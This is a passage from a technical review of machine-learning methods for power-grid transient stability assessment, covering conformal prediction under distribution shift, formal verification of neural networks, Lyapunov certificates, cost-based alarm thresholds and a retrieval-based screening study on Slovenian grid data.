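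Finding enough unstable cases is difficult. If 5% of operating conditions are unstable, engineers need about 1,980 random simulations to get 99 unstable cases. Sampling near the security boundary would produce them faster, but those cases would not resemble the unstable cases that occur in operation.

A stricter limit on missed instabilities raises the cut-off for "unstable", so more stable cases get both labels and go to simulation. Engineers can set the coverage separately for each class, for example at 99% for unstable cases and 90% for stable ones.

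Weighting gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = probability density of x now / probability density of x at calibration

If high-load conditions rise from 20% of cases to 60%, each high-load calibration case gets a weight of 3 and every other case a weight of 0.5. The cut-off is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that this method requires the rule linking input to outcome to stay the same. In the inertia example, every weight equals 1, so weighting has no effect and coverage stays at 55%. Weighting also fails if new loads lie beyond all the calibration cases, because there are no similar cases to weight more heavily.

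The weights are hard to estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) names this as a main obstacle to practical use, especially with many inputs. Arowolo and colleagues described each operating condition on the 68-bus grid with 272 numbers, and a few thousand cases are too few to estimate how common each combination has become. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids estimating one exact set of weights by guaranteeing coverage for a family of shifts. Engineers have to choose the family beforehand, and the guarantee does not cover shifts outside it.

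Online recalibration adjusts the target after each answer. One common rule is

next δ = δ + γ · (0.10 − miss)

Here δ is the miss rate used to set the next cut-off, and "miss" is 1 if the last set did not contain the true label and 0 if it did. With γ at 0.02, a miss lowers δ by 0.018 and a correct set raises it by 0.002. Starting from 0.10, six misses in a row take δ below zero, and every case then gets both labels until δ rises above zero again.

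*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) explains that this approach reaches the target coverage over long intervals, however the data change. The approach does not prevent the first misses after a sudden change, and any of them could be a missed instability. It is also hard to apply to pre-fault assessment, because most of the contingencies a model assesses never happen, so only a simulation can show whether its answer was right.

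Auditing uses extra computation to simulate a random sample of current cases. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies this to line overloads after an outage, which is a static problem. Software checks the sample with full power flow calculations and uses the results to limit the rate of missed violations in each time window. Because the sample comes from current operation, the guarantee holds under any shift between the training data and current conditions.

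The same principle could apply to transient stability. If engineers simulated 300 randomly chosen cases that the model calls stable and found no instability, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's "stable" answers were wrong. At 56 seconds each, the simulations would take almost five hours on one processor or about three minutes on 100. The result would apply only until the grid changed again.

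### Tests on grid data

Few published studies apply conformal prediction to transient stability and then test it after deliberately changing the grid. Two studies of related problems measured coverage under conditions close to those used for calibration.

Mollaali, Zufferey and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Prediction of Post-Fault Voltage Trajectories*, predicted how the voltage at one bus of the 39-bus grid would develop after a fault. They varied the loads by up to 30%, placed short circuits at random points on the lines, and cleared them after 100 to 333 milliseconds. A neural operator received the voltage up to half a second after the fault cleared, then predicted lower and upper limits for the rest of the trajectory. These limits were meant to enclose 95% of the true values.

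| Version of the model | Share of true values inside the band |
|---|---|
| Trained on 6,000 trajectories from neighbouring buses | 76.18% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 trajectories from the target bus | 81.47% |
| Calibrated on 100 more trajectories | About 95% |

Without calibration, the fine-tuned model's bands missed almost four times as many true voltages as intended, even though nothing about the grid had changed. To calibrate the bands, the researchers measured how far the true voltages fell outside them and added a cut-off based on these distances to both sides of every band. This restored coverage but made the bands wider. Stable trajectories lost relatively more precision than unstable ones because their bands were narrow to begin with. With less training data and a shorter observation time, coverage stayed somewhat below the target.

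The 95% refers to individual moments, so a band can contain 95% of a trajectory and still miss the deepest voltage dip, which may be what causes equipment to disconnect.

In September 2026, Sadeghi, Miller and colleagues published *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support*, which uses measurements from a real 180-kilowatt generator. Their surrogate model predicts voltage and frequency after planned load changes, which are much milder disturbances than short circuits. They calibrated the model's uncertainty bands on 48 load changes, with a target coverage of 90%, and tested them on 96 others from a separate run of the same machine.

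| Active power | Reactive power | Test events | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | 31 | 90.66% |
| Rises | Falls | 22 | 92.76% |
| Falls | Rises | 15 | 83.12% |
| Falls | Falls | 28 | 92.22% |
| All measurements, including steady operation | | 96 | 90.17% |

Overall coverage almost exactly matched the target, but coverage for the rarest type of event fell about seven percentage points short. The researchers had tried to prevent this by calibrating separately by the size and direction of the load change and the time since it happened. If a group had fewer than 120 measurements, the software used a broader group.

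At 200 measurements per second, 120 measurements cover only 0.6 seconds and may come from very few events. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited calibration data, though with 15 test events, chance may also have contributed. The rank argument does not strictly apply because measurements taken a few milliseconds apart are strongly related. The researchers therefore use it as a guide and rely on the measured coverage.

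They advise operators to treat load changes outside the calibrated range as unsupported, recalibrate when operating conditions change, and update the surrogate itself when the machine or its controller changes. If a band crosses a voltage or frequency limit, the operator should be cautious or check the case with a more detailed model.

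## What can be proved about a trained model?

Because a trained neural network is a fixed formula, engineers can prove how it will answer for every input in a range, including untested ones. But such a proof does not show that the network judges the grid's stability correctly. Energy functions allow proofs about the grid's own equations, though on large grids these proofs usually require simplified models.

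### From a neural network to linear constraints

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced formal verification of neural networks to power systems. Their networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which calculates a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs z = max(u, 0). Everything else in the network is linear, so only the bend at zero prevents the use of ordinary linear optimisation.

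An extra variable r, which can only be 0 or 1, removes this obstacle. If u always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the unit is equivalent to four linear constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ U · r, z ≤ u − L(1 − r)

If r is 0, the first and third constraints force z to be 0. If r is 1, the second and fourth force z to equal u.

A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear problems with such variables, can now search over the inputs. It starts from a condition that the network calls secure and minimises ε, subject to three requirements:

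- No input differs from its starting value by more than ε.
- The constraints for every unit hold.
- The network's score for "insecure" is at least as high as its score for "secure".

No change smaller than the resulting ε can alter the model's answer, so the solver has certified every input inside a box around the starting condition. It also returns an input at the edge of the box where the answer flips.

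The single generator from the earlier examples, with an inertia constant H of 5 seconds, survives a 0.2-second fault at loads up to 1.12. Suppose a network with one unit calculates 0.12 − max(load − 1.00, 0) and answers "stable" if the result is positive. The solver starts at a load of 1.00. If r is 0, the result is always 0.12, so the answer cannot change. If r is 1, the result reaches zero at a load of 1.12. The smallest ε that changes the answer is therefore 0.12, and the network provably answers "stable" for every load between 0.88 and 1.12.

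With 150 units, there are 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of zeros and ones. Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but solving time can still grow very quickly with network size.

### Results on 9, 14 and 162 buses

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested four tasks, none of which concerned transient stability. Three concerned static security after line outages. The fourth, on the 14-bus grid, also covered small-signal stability, which is whether small oscillations die out.

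To make the proofs faster, the researchers set 80% of each network's coefficients to zero and retrained the rest. The accuracy figures below are for these sparse networks.

| Grid and power flow model | ReLU units | Accuracy | Solver time, full network | Solver time, sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, linear | 150 | 97.8% | 5.5 s on average | 0.3 s on average |
| 162 buses, linear | 400 | 99.4% | No answer in 50 minutes | 22 to 30 s |
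| 14 buses, nonlinear | 150 | 99.8% | Not given | Not given |
| 162 buses, nonlinear | 300 | 90.5% | Not given | Not given |

On the 9-bus grid, sparsity lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point and cut the solver time for one harder question from almost eight minutes to about two seconds.

The solver also found small changes that flip the model's answer. A flip is correct if the change crosses the true security boundary, so the researchers checked each case with a conventional calculation. On the 14-bus grid, reducing each of four generator outputs by 0.5% of its range changed the model's answer from a correct "secure" to a wrong "insecure".

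Another, more dangerous error occurred on the 162-bus grid, where the network classified an insecure condition as secure. The solver started from zero generation, which is insecure, and searched for the nearest condition that the network classified as secure. It found one at a distance of 65.2% of the input range, but an exact calculation showed that the nearest truly secure condition was at least 66.2% away.

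The network for the nonlinear 162-bus task was much more fragile. A change of at most 0.1% led to a wrong answer in 4.2% of the test cases, and a change of at most 1% did so in 31.6%. Measurement errors can be this large. However, the researchers had placed many cases near the boundary, so these shares would probably be lower under ordinary operating conditions.

Such counterexamples are useful training data. On the 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 of them raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test cases with a false flip within a 10% change fell from 2.9% to 0.9%.

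### Using proofs to choose training data

*Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022) used verification during training to choose which cases to simulate next. The paper again dealt with small-signal stability. Its network predicted how well oscillations would die out after the loss of any one turbine on a planned North Sea grid with five wind farms.

The researchers paused training and ran a solver from each of the 16 corners of the four-dimensional input range. From each corner that was not already close to the stability limit, the solver found the largest box in which the partly trained network's predictions stayed on one side of that limit. They then simulated 200 new cases outside these boxes, where the boundary should lie.

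The boxes excluded only 40% to 50% of the input range, so many new cases were still far from the boundary. A simpler method gave more accurate predictions near the limit. It evaluated the network at a million random points and simulated 200 of those with predictions close to the limit. Both methods use the unfinished network to choose cases, so neither is likely to add cases in a region that the network confidently misjudges.

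Verification was more clearly useful for measuring how far a region extends in which the model gives the same answer. When the researchers estimated this from random points instead, one run came close to the proven value after about 1,100 points, while another needed hundreds of thousands.

### Faster verifiers

Newer verifiers start with approximate limits and refine them only where necessary. α,β-CROWN, a leading one, replaces each bend in the network's activation functions with straight lines above and below it, then calculates a lower limit on the network's score. If that limit is still in the "stable" range, the proof is complete.

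Suppose two units receive the same number x, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always 0. The first unit's output is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at least αx for any α between 0 and 1. With α at 0 or 1, these bounds allow a difference of up to 1. Setting α to 0.5 lowers that limit to 0.5. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives the exact answer, because both units are linear on each half.

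With enough time, such splitting settles any question about a ReLU network. In practice, engineers set a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if it reaches that limit (*Toward AI Trustworthiness*, 2026).

A grid has many limits to check at once. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, combined them using the identity

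min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0)

A few extra ReLU layers then compute the worst violation among hundreds of limits, and the verifier can handle these layers directly. Reported speedups over a standard mixed-integer solver can exceed a factor of 100. However, the networks were built to schedule generation, not to assess stability.

*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) applies the verifier α,β-CROWN to transient stability on a 500-bus grid. A neural network predicts the transient stability index from the loads and the output of each power plant, and an optimisation program uses the network to find a low-cost schedule with a positive index. The verifier then checks whether the index stays positive for every combination of load and renewable output within a set distance of the forecast. The program uses the result to adjust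 the required stability margin. The certified schedules cost only slightly more. The proof applies to the predicted index, which may differ from a simulated one.

The certified limit on a network's worst error can be far higher than any error seen in tests. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the voltages of the cheapest generation schedule. On a 793-bus grid, an ordinary network exceeded the voltage limits by at most 0.01 per unit in 5,000 test cases. For the full range of loads, the verifier could guarantee only that the violation would stay below 53 per unit, although normal voltage is about 1. The true worst case lies between these figures, and the gap is wide because the verifier's bounds were loose and its time was limited.

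The researchers then added the worst-case bound to the training loss. This reduced the guaranteed maximum to 0.35 per unit, while the largest violation in the tests rose to 0.05. Training took about 28 hours instead of 20. The researchers acknowledge that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use.

### What a certificate covers

A proof applies to one set of network weights, one range of inputs and one property, such as "the network classifies every input in this range as stable". Fine-tuning changes the weights, so engineers need a new proof afterwards.

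In the one-unit example, the solver proved that the network classifies every load between 0.88 and 1.12 as stable. If the generator's inertia halves, the true limit drops to 0.85, and the generator loses synchronism at every load in the certified range. The proof is still valid because the network's formula has not changed.

A certified region can also contain misclassified conditions from the start. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found that the sparse network classified every condition in a box slightly larger than the truly secure one as secure, so it provably misclassifies some insecure conditions.

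To prove that the network agrees with the physics, engineers also need to know where the true boundary lies. The researchers could calculate this for the insecure region on the 162-bus grid because their simplified power flow equations were linear. Transient stability depends on nonlinear differential equations, whose solutions the same kind of solver cannot search exactly. Engineers can simulate each counterexample a verifier returns, but this checks only those cases, not the whole region.

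### Error bounds for predicted trajectories

A surrogate's predicted trajectory is easier to compare with the physics, because engineers can insert it into the equations. The residual is the amount by which it violates them. If the residual never exceeds r, and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories can separate, a standard result gives

error after time t ≤ e^(Lt) · (starting error) + (r/L) · (e^(Lt) − 1)

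For the example generator, with a peak transfer of 2.0 and H of 5 seconds, L is about 7.9 per second if speed is measured in suitable units. The bound allows a starting error to grow by a factor of about 2,800 in one second and almost 8 million in two. Actual errors usually grow much less, so such a bound can become too loose to be useful long before a swing is over.

Hao and colleagues proved a related estimate for their surrogate, which relates the residual to the error in the trajectory, and that error to the error in the critical clearing time. Because their two networks join exactly, the estimate needs no extra term for a jump when the fault ends. But it is local, so it is not a guarantee for every operating condition.

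The residual also needs a bound at every moment, not just at the points where the computer checked it. Interval arithmetic can provide one by calculating with ranges of numbers that are certain to contain the exact values. *Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) used it to prove that the true solution of a differential equation lies between two learned curves.

For a single quantity, a curve that starts above the solution and always rises faster than the equation requires stays above it. This argument does not carry over directly to a rotor, because its angle and speed affect each other. Tanaka and Yatabe tested their method on general equations, not on grid models.

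### Energy functions

A Lyapunov function, named after a Russian mathematician, assigns a number V to every state of the grid. V is zero at the steady state after the fault and positive around it. If the rate of change of the state x is f(x), V must also satisfy

dV/dt = ∇V · f(x) < 0

everywhere in a region except at the steady state itself. V then falls as the grid moves. A state with V below a suitable limit cannot cross that limit, so the grid must settle. All such states belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the grid returns to its steady state.

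For the single generator, V is the energy from the equal-area criterion:

V = (H/ω)(dδ/dt)² + Pmax(cos δ0 − cos δ) − Pm(δ − δ0)

The first term is kinetic energy, and the other two are the energy stored by moving the rotor away from its resting angle δ0. With some damping, V falls over time. The stability limit is the value of V when the rotor is at rest at the angle π − δ0. At a load of 1.0, this limit is 1.37. V is 0.92 when the 0.2-second fault ends, so the rotor settles, with the energy margin of 0.45 mentioned earlier.

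On a grid with many machines, the certified region is usually smaller than the true region of attraction. A state outside the certified region may still be stable, so engineers have to simulate it. If the model is correct, this conservatism causes false alarms but never a missed instability.

The equations also have to be simple enough for a proof. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) note in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* that no general energy function exists for networks with substantial losses. Researchers therefore use optimisation to search for other functions. *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment* (2014) introduced a method that gives many candidate functions instead of a single energy formula.

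*Geometry-based Estimation of Stability Region* (2015) explains the main step. Power flow depends on the sine of angle differences, and the method encloses this curve between straight lines that are valid over a limited range of angles. A solver then finds a function that never increases over time for any curve between those lines. The proof must cover many curves besides the real one, which makes the method conservative, so it may fail to certify some stable states. The functions can also have awkward shapes that make the method hard to apply to large grids. To avoid these shapes, *A Framework for Robust Assessment of Power Grid Stability and Resiliency* (2015) uses quadratic functions.

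### Learned Lyapunov functions

A neural network can also represent the Lyapunov function V. Engineers train it to meet the Lyapunov conditions at sample points, and a solver then searches the whole region for points where the conditions fail. Engineers add any such points to the training data. If the solver proves that none exist, V is a valid Lyapunov function for the modelled equations, however the network was trained.

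Many studies use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which can check logical statements about nonlinear formulas. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses one because training alone gives no formal guarantee. These solvers slow down rapidly as the number of variables grows. Liu and colleagues studied electric railways in which several converter substations supply the same overhead line. With four or five substations, an SMT check took hours or failed to finish, even for one operating condition.

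Their alternative evaluates V on a mesh of points. If no state in the region is farther than h from a mesh point, they require at every point that

∇V · f(x) < −L_V(1 + L_f)h

Here L_V bounds the steepness of V, and L_f bounds how quickly the grid's motion changes from one state to another. The right-hand side is a safety margin for the gaps between points. Training was up to 12 times faster than with an SMT solver, and the estimated region of attraction was up to 33.5 times larger than with a classical method.

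The guarantee is weaker because the researchers estimated both constants instead of proving upper bounds for them. They took L_V from the steepest slope found on the mesh and L_f from the equations at the steady state. Either estimate could be too low elsewhere. The model also leaves out changes in voltage magnitude and describes each substation by a single angle. Even with these simplifications, a mesh with 100 points per angle has a million points for three substations and 10 billion for five.

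The verifier α,β-CROWN can also check Lyapunov conditions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it calculates certified bounds on such a condition and divides the region wherever the bounds are too loose.

Some studies use the word "verification" for a weaker check. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) tests learned stability conditions on random samples, retrains on any counterexamples, and describes conditions that pass this test as "almost certainly valid". *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach. Finding no counterexample is statistical evidence that the conditions hold, but they could still fail in a small region between the samples.

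### Certificates with outdated parameters

A Lyapunov certificate can be wrong if the equations use incorrect parameters. Suppose an outage lowers the example generator's peak transfer from 2.0 to 1.6, but the software still uses the old value. At a load of 1.0, the software receives the correct angle and speed at the end of the 0.2-second fault and calculates V as 1.05. This is below the old limit of 1.37, so the software certifies the generator as stable. With the correct peak transfer, V is 0.83, which is above the new limit of 0.71, and the generator loses synchronism.

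An outdated inertia value is just as dangerous when engineers calculate a fault's effect in advance, because in this example halving the inertia constant H makes the energy margin negative.

An operator who learns a parameter's new value can correct the single-generator formula immediately, but a learned Lyapunov function needs another check and possibly more training. Engineers can instead require the proof to hold for a range of parameter values, but this generally shrinks the certified region. The proof also applies only if the range includes the true value, so a converter setting the operator doesn't know about can still invalidate the result.

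## What happens when such a model is used on an operating grid?

Operators who use a learned model have to decide when to act on its predictions and which cases still need a simulation. A method tested on seven months of data from the Slovenian grid caught almost all unsafe states, but only by sending four out of five states to the simulator. There is little public evidence that any operator relies on a learned model to assess transient stability in routine operation.

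### Setting the alarm by cost

A classifier normally raises an alarm when its estimated probability of instability exceeds 50%. This threshold makes sense only if a missed instability and a false alarm cost the same. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) compares expected costs instead.

Let p be the model's probability of instability. If the operator treats the case as stable, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed instability. If the operator acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is cheaper when

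p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false alarm costs $10,000 and a missed instability costs $10 million, the operator should act whenever the predicted probability of instability exceeds about 0.1%. That includes a case with a predicted 99.8% chance of being stable.

This simple version suits post-fault assessment, where the fault has already happened. Before a fault, a missed instability costs money only if the fault then occurs. Cremer and Strbac therefore include the likelihood q of the fault:

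p > C_false(1 − q) / (C_false(1 − q) + C_missed · q)

With the same two costs, the threshold depends heavily on q:

| Likelihood of the fault | Act if the probability of instability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% (the terms in q cancel out) | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.02% | 83% |

A threshold as high as 83% can be reasonable when the fault itself is unlikely. If a fault has a 0.02% chance of occurring, the expected loss is only $2,000 even when the fault is certain to cause instability, and prevention costs $10,000. When a storm makes a line fault more likely, engineers can recalculate the threshold immediately, without retraining the model.

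The N-1 criterion doesn't allow this reasoning, because the grid has to survive every contingency on the list, however unlikely. Cremer and Strbac note that European operators seldom used probabilities in short-term reliability management. Many found probabilistic criteria complex and were satisfied with the existing ones.

### Why the threshold depends on calibration

A threshold of 0.1% is useful only if the model can distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. Cremer and Strbac used an ensemble of small decision trees, whose raw output is a weighted vote s rather than a true probability. They converted it with a method called Platt scaling:

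p(stable) = 1 / (1 + e^(as + b))

The parameters a and b were fitted to the outcomes of 875 cases set aside for this purpose. On a six-bus grid, this reduced the average squared gap between predicted and observed shares of secure cases from 0.077 to 0.003. Applying the cost-based threshold directly to the raw votes led to high costs, especially when a missed alarm cost much more than a false one.

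A model that is well calibrated on average can still be inaccurate at very low risks. Even if all 875 cases had a true risk of 0.1%, engineers would expect fewer than one to be unstable. They would need about 3,000 simulated cases with no instability to be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1%.

A shift in operating conditions can then make the predicted probabilities wrong. If the share of unstable cases rises from 5% to 20%, the odds of instability rise by a factor of 4.75, so a case with a predicted risk of 0.05% has an actual risk of 0.24%. The operator would accept it, although its actual risk is more than twice the threshold.

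In the earlier single-generator example, halving the inertia lowers the true load limit from 1.12 to 0.85. An operator who still uses the old model, but with the 0.1% threshold, acts at a load of about 0.98 and misses only the unstable cases between 0.85 and 0.98. The lower threshold halves the number of missed instabilities, but it also causes false alarms between 0.98 and 1.12 when the inertia has not changed.

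### Choosing which cases to simulate

Operators can also use expected costs to decide which cases to simulate first. For each combination of operating condition and contingency, Cremer and Strbac calculate the expected cost of relying on the model's answer and multiply it by the likelihood of that operating condition. They then simulate the combinations from the highest result to the lowest until computing time runs out.

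| Test | Combinations | Wrong answers from the model | Simulated | Wrong answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-bus grid, one contingency | 1,500 | 20 | 59 | All |
| French grid, 11 contingencies | 16,500 | 1,093 | 2,215 | Half |

On the French grid, randomly selecting the same number of cases would have found about 13% of the errors. The ranking did clearly better, but about 4% of the answers left unsimulated were still wrong. Expected cost fell by half after 1,167 simulations, faster than the number of errors, because high-cost errors tended to come first in the ranking.

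Both tests assessed static security, not transient stability. The French data came from earlier time-domain simulations of the transmission system, from which the researchers took average overloads after a contingency. They also drew the fault likelihoods and costs for the French test at random from short lists, because real values are hard to estimate.

In the researchers' tests, an error by a factor of 100 in these estimates for a single contingency only slightly slowed the reduction in cost. The remaining cost rose significantly when they overestimated either the likelihoods or the costs of all 11 contingencies by a factor of 10, and drastically when they overestimated both. Even then, the ranking did better than a standard classifier without a cost-based threshold.

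A more basic weakness is that the ranking relies on the probabilities of the model it is meant to check. In the inertia example, the old model gives a risk of about two in a million at a load of 0.86, where the generator is now unstable. This case would rank near the bottom, so the operator would probably never simulate it. The training and test cases for the French grid came from the same data set, so the test could not reveal such errors.

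### A Slovenian test of abstention

An alternative is to give no answer unless the archive of past simulations contains a comparable case. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, published in October 2026, tested this on the Slovenian records from ELES described earlier. The method estimates critical clearing times in four steps:

1. Software describes the current operating condition by its voltages, angles and power flows, and puts these values on a common scale.
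2. It searches the archive for states with exactly the same line status. On ELES data, all 907 status indicators have to match. If there is no such state, the method abstains.
3. It retrieves up to 100 of the most similar matching states, along with their simulated outcomes.
4. For a given fault location, it groups the outcomes by critical generator, the machine that moves furthest from the others when synchronism is lost. It picks the group with the most support and averages its clearing times.

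The average gives each past case a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from the current condition. A case at distance 2 therefore counts 37% as much as one at distance 1. Engineers can look up every past case behind an estimate, which they cannot do with a neural network.

The researchers compared the real archive with a synthetic one for the 39-bus grid:

| | Synthetic 39-bus archive | ELES archive |
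|---|---|---|
| Operating states | 21,783 | 4,393 |
| Combinations of state and fault | 1,044,797 | 322,823 |
| Different line layouts | 1 | 1,785 |
| Archive coverage | 99.9996% | 73.47% |

The synthetic archive has almost complete coverage because its line layout never changes. On ELES data, the method could give at least one estimate for 76% of the states but could assess every fault in only 60%.

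The ELES data use real operating conditions and simulated faults. For each hourly state, engineers combined a detailed model of Slovenia with a simpler one of the neighbouring grids. They rejected the result if its line flows and voltages differed from field measurements by more than 5% on average. They then simulated short circuits on up to 172 lines and calculated each critical clearing time to a hundredth of a second. The data are much more realistic than those from a standard test grid, but the study cannot show how well the simulator predicts a real loss of synchronism.

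### What a live system could retrieve

The 73.47% coverage figure includes matches with states recorded after the state being matched, which a control room would not have. Counting only matches with earlier states reduces coverage to 56.34%.

Accuracy suffered much less. On the cases the method could still answer, the average error rose 10%, from 48 to 53 milliseconds. The main problem was therefore that the method lacked past cases on which to base its estimates.

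An archive that engineers build once and never update would be almost useless under this matching rule. The researchers tested nine cut-off dates and found that at most 2.84% of later states had a match from before the cut-off. The share was this low because of the short-lived line layouts described earlier.

Keeping the archive up to date takes many simulations. For each fault, the search for a clearing time starts with a range of 1.94 seconds and halves it until it is no wider than 0.01 seconds, which takes about eight simulations. An average ELES state has 73 faults, so it needs almost 600 simulations.

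The 56.34% figure depends on engineers simulating every state and adding it to the archive before the next one arrives. In practice, they would use the method to avoid some of these simulations. The archive would then gain fewer cases for later hours, so coverage could fall further. The study did not test this.

### Screening at 200 milliseconds

The researchers also used the method to decide which states to simulate in full. They counted a state as unsafe if any of its simulated faults had a critical clearing time below a chosen threshold. The method selected a state for simulation if its lowest estimated clearing time was below the threshold or if any fault had no estimate.

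| Archive and threshold | States that were unsafe | Unsafe states caught | All states referred | Unsafe share of the states not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, 200 ms | 27.1% | 94.47% | 27.49% | 2.1% |
| ELES, 200 ms | 62.37% | 97.52% | 81.27% | 8.3% |
| ELES, 150 ms | 15.2% | 92.49% | 51.10% | 2.3% |
| ELES, 100 ms | 0% | Not applicable | 40.31% | 0% |

At 200 milliseconds, the method caught 97.52% of the unsafe ELES states but referred 81.27% of all states. Many of these referrals were unavoidable, because 62.37% of the states were unsafe by this definition. Referring the same number of states at random would have caught about 81% of the unsafe ones.

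The method cleared 823 of the 4,393 states without simulation. Despite its high recall, 68 of the cleared states were unsafe, so about one in twelve "safe" answers was wrong. It correctly cleared 755 of the 1,653 safe states, so it avoided less than half of the simulations that a perfect screening method would have.

"Unsafe" here does not mean the Slovenian grid was close to a blackout, because the 200-millisecond threshold includes a wide margin. Protection typically clears a fault in about 100 milliseconds, and none of the states had a clearing time below that. With a threshold of 100 milliseconds, the method still referred 40% of the states, all because the archive lacked a matching case for at least one fault.

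These results also used later states as matches. If the method could use only earlier states, more faults would lack an estimate, so it would have to refer even more states.

### Comparison with gradient boosting

The study compared retrieval with several trained models, including gradient boosting, which adds many small decision trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining error. The table shows the average error in critical clearing time. Each row uses its own set of cases, so only the two methods within a row can be compared.

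| Test | Retrieval | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| 39-bus grid | 19 ms | 16 ms |
| ELES, past and future states available | 51 ms | 55 ms |
| ELES, retrieval limited to earlier states | 53 ms | 56 ms |
| ELES, no states within three hours | 90 ms | 60 ms |

Retrieval was slightly more accurate than gradient boosting on ELES data, but only because the archive usually contained a nearly identical state from an hour or two earlier or later. Removing all states within three hours of the one being assessed raised retrieval's error by 77%. Gradient boosting's error rose by only 9% when it was retrained without those states.

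In the test limited to earlier states, retrieval was about 5% more accurate than gradient boosting, even though gradient boosting had the advantage of training data that still included later states. Retrieval could therefore be a reasonable choice in a control room with a continuously updated archive, whenever it finds a match.

On the 39-bus grid, another tree-based model had an average error of 5 milliseconds, about a quarter of the average error for retrieval. This suggests that trained models are more accurate than retrieval when the data densely cover the range of conditions and the grid layout does not change.

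Some errors were much larger than the averages. On ELES data, half of retrieval's estimates were within 10 milliseconds, but one in a hundred was off by 590 milliseconds or more. The corresponding figure for gradient boosting was 585 milliseconds. An error this large can make an unsafe fault look safe by a wide margin.

When the two methods referred the same number of states during screening, gradient boosting caught 96.42% of the unsafe states and retrieval caught 96.82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gradient boosting can also work with fewer referrals because it gives an estimate for every case. Retrieval had to refer at least 42.7% of the states in this test because the archive had no match for at least one fault in each of them. Where the archive has no match, gradient boosting's estimates aren't backed by a comparable case, so operators have to decide whether to trust them.

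Neighbouring hours also affect ordinary tests of trained models. *A Unified Machine Learning Approach for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Grids* (Tan, 2019) gives a small example from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The training data came from an 18-bus test grid, with generation schedules at five-minute intervals over one day. Errors in the critical clearing time were small for other moments of that day and much larger for a different day. Even after 20% of the second day's cases were added to the training data, a random forest's accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 98.4% on the first day.

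### Warning signals that changed rank

The Slovenian researchers tested seven signals that might show which estimates to distrust. They sorted the estimates by each signal and withheld the least trusted ones, up to half. Each signal's score compares the average error of the remaining estimates with the error when estimates are withheld at random. A score of 1 means the signal is no better than random, and lower is better.

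| Signal | Score on 39 buses | Rank | Score on ELES | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the retrieved clearing times | 0.765 | 1 | 0.882 | 2 |
| Number of past states behind the estimate | 0.905 | 2 (tied) | 0.913 | 3 |
| Distance to the nearest past state | 1.034 | 6 | 0.814 | 1 |
| Similarity of the retrieved states to each other | 1.047 | 7 | 0.972 | 6 |

Distance to the nearest past state was the best signal on the real ELES data but worse than random on the 39-bus grid, so an operator who chose it from tests on the ELES data could not rely on it elsewhere. The spread of the retrieved clearing times was useful on both, but calculating it requires at least two past cases. For more than a fifth of the ELES estimates, at least one of the seven signals was undefined because there were too few past cases.

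Similar conditions predicted similar outcomes less well on ELES data than on the 39-bus grid. The rank correlation between the distance separating two states and the difference in their clearing times was 0.84 on the 39-bus grid but only 0.14 on ELES data. Distance may still have worked as a warning on ELES data because a very small distance usually means that the archive contains a state from a neighbouring hour.

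None of the signals gives a probability of error. The researchers suggest conformal prediction, described earlier, as a next step but did not test it.

### Foreign lines and missing simulations

Coverage on the ELES data is low partly because the matching rule is strict. All the lines whose status changed during the seven months were in neighbouring grids. When the researchers matched only Slovenian lines and loads, all 4,393 states counted as having the same layout, and almost every state had an earlier match.

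The researchers also switched off the strict rule for three samples of 300 states. In the cases that both versions could answer, the average error was lower without the rule, but the largest error was between 4.5% and 22% higher. A line in a neighbouring country can affect flows in Slovenia, so ignoring all foreign lines may not be safe. The study does not show that real grids always break up into thousands of incompatible layouts.

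States with the same line status can also have different inertia. The researchers compared about 10,700 pairs of such states, and in 98.8% of them the running generators differed, typically by 11 machines. For the same fault and critical generator, clearing times differed by an average of 58 milliseconds when different machines were running and 21 milliseconds when the same ones were. Inertia may not explain that whole gap, because only 128 pairs had the same machines running, and these probably also had similar loads.

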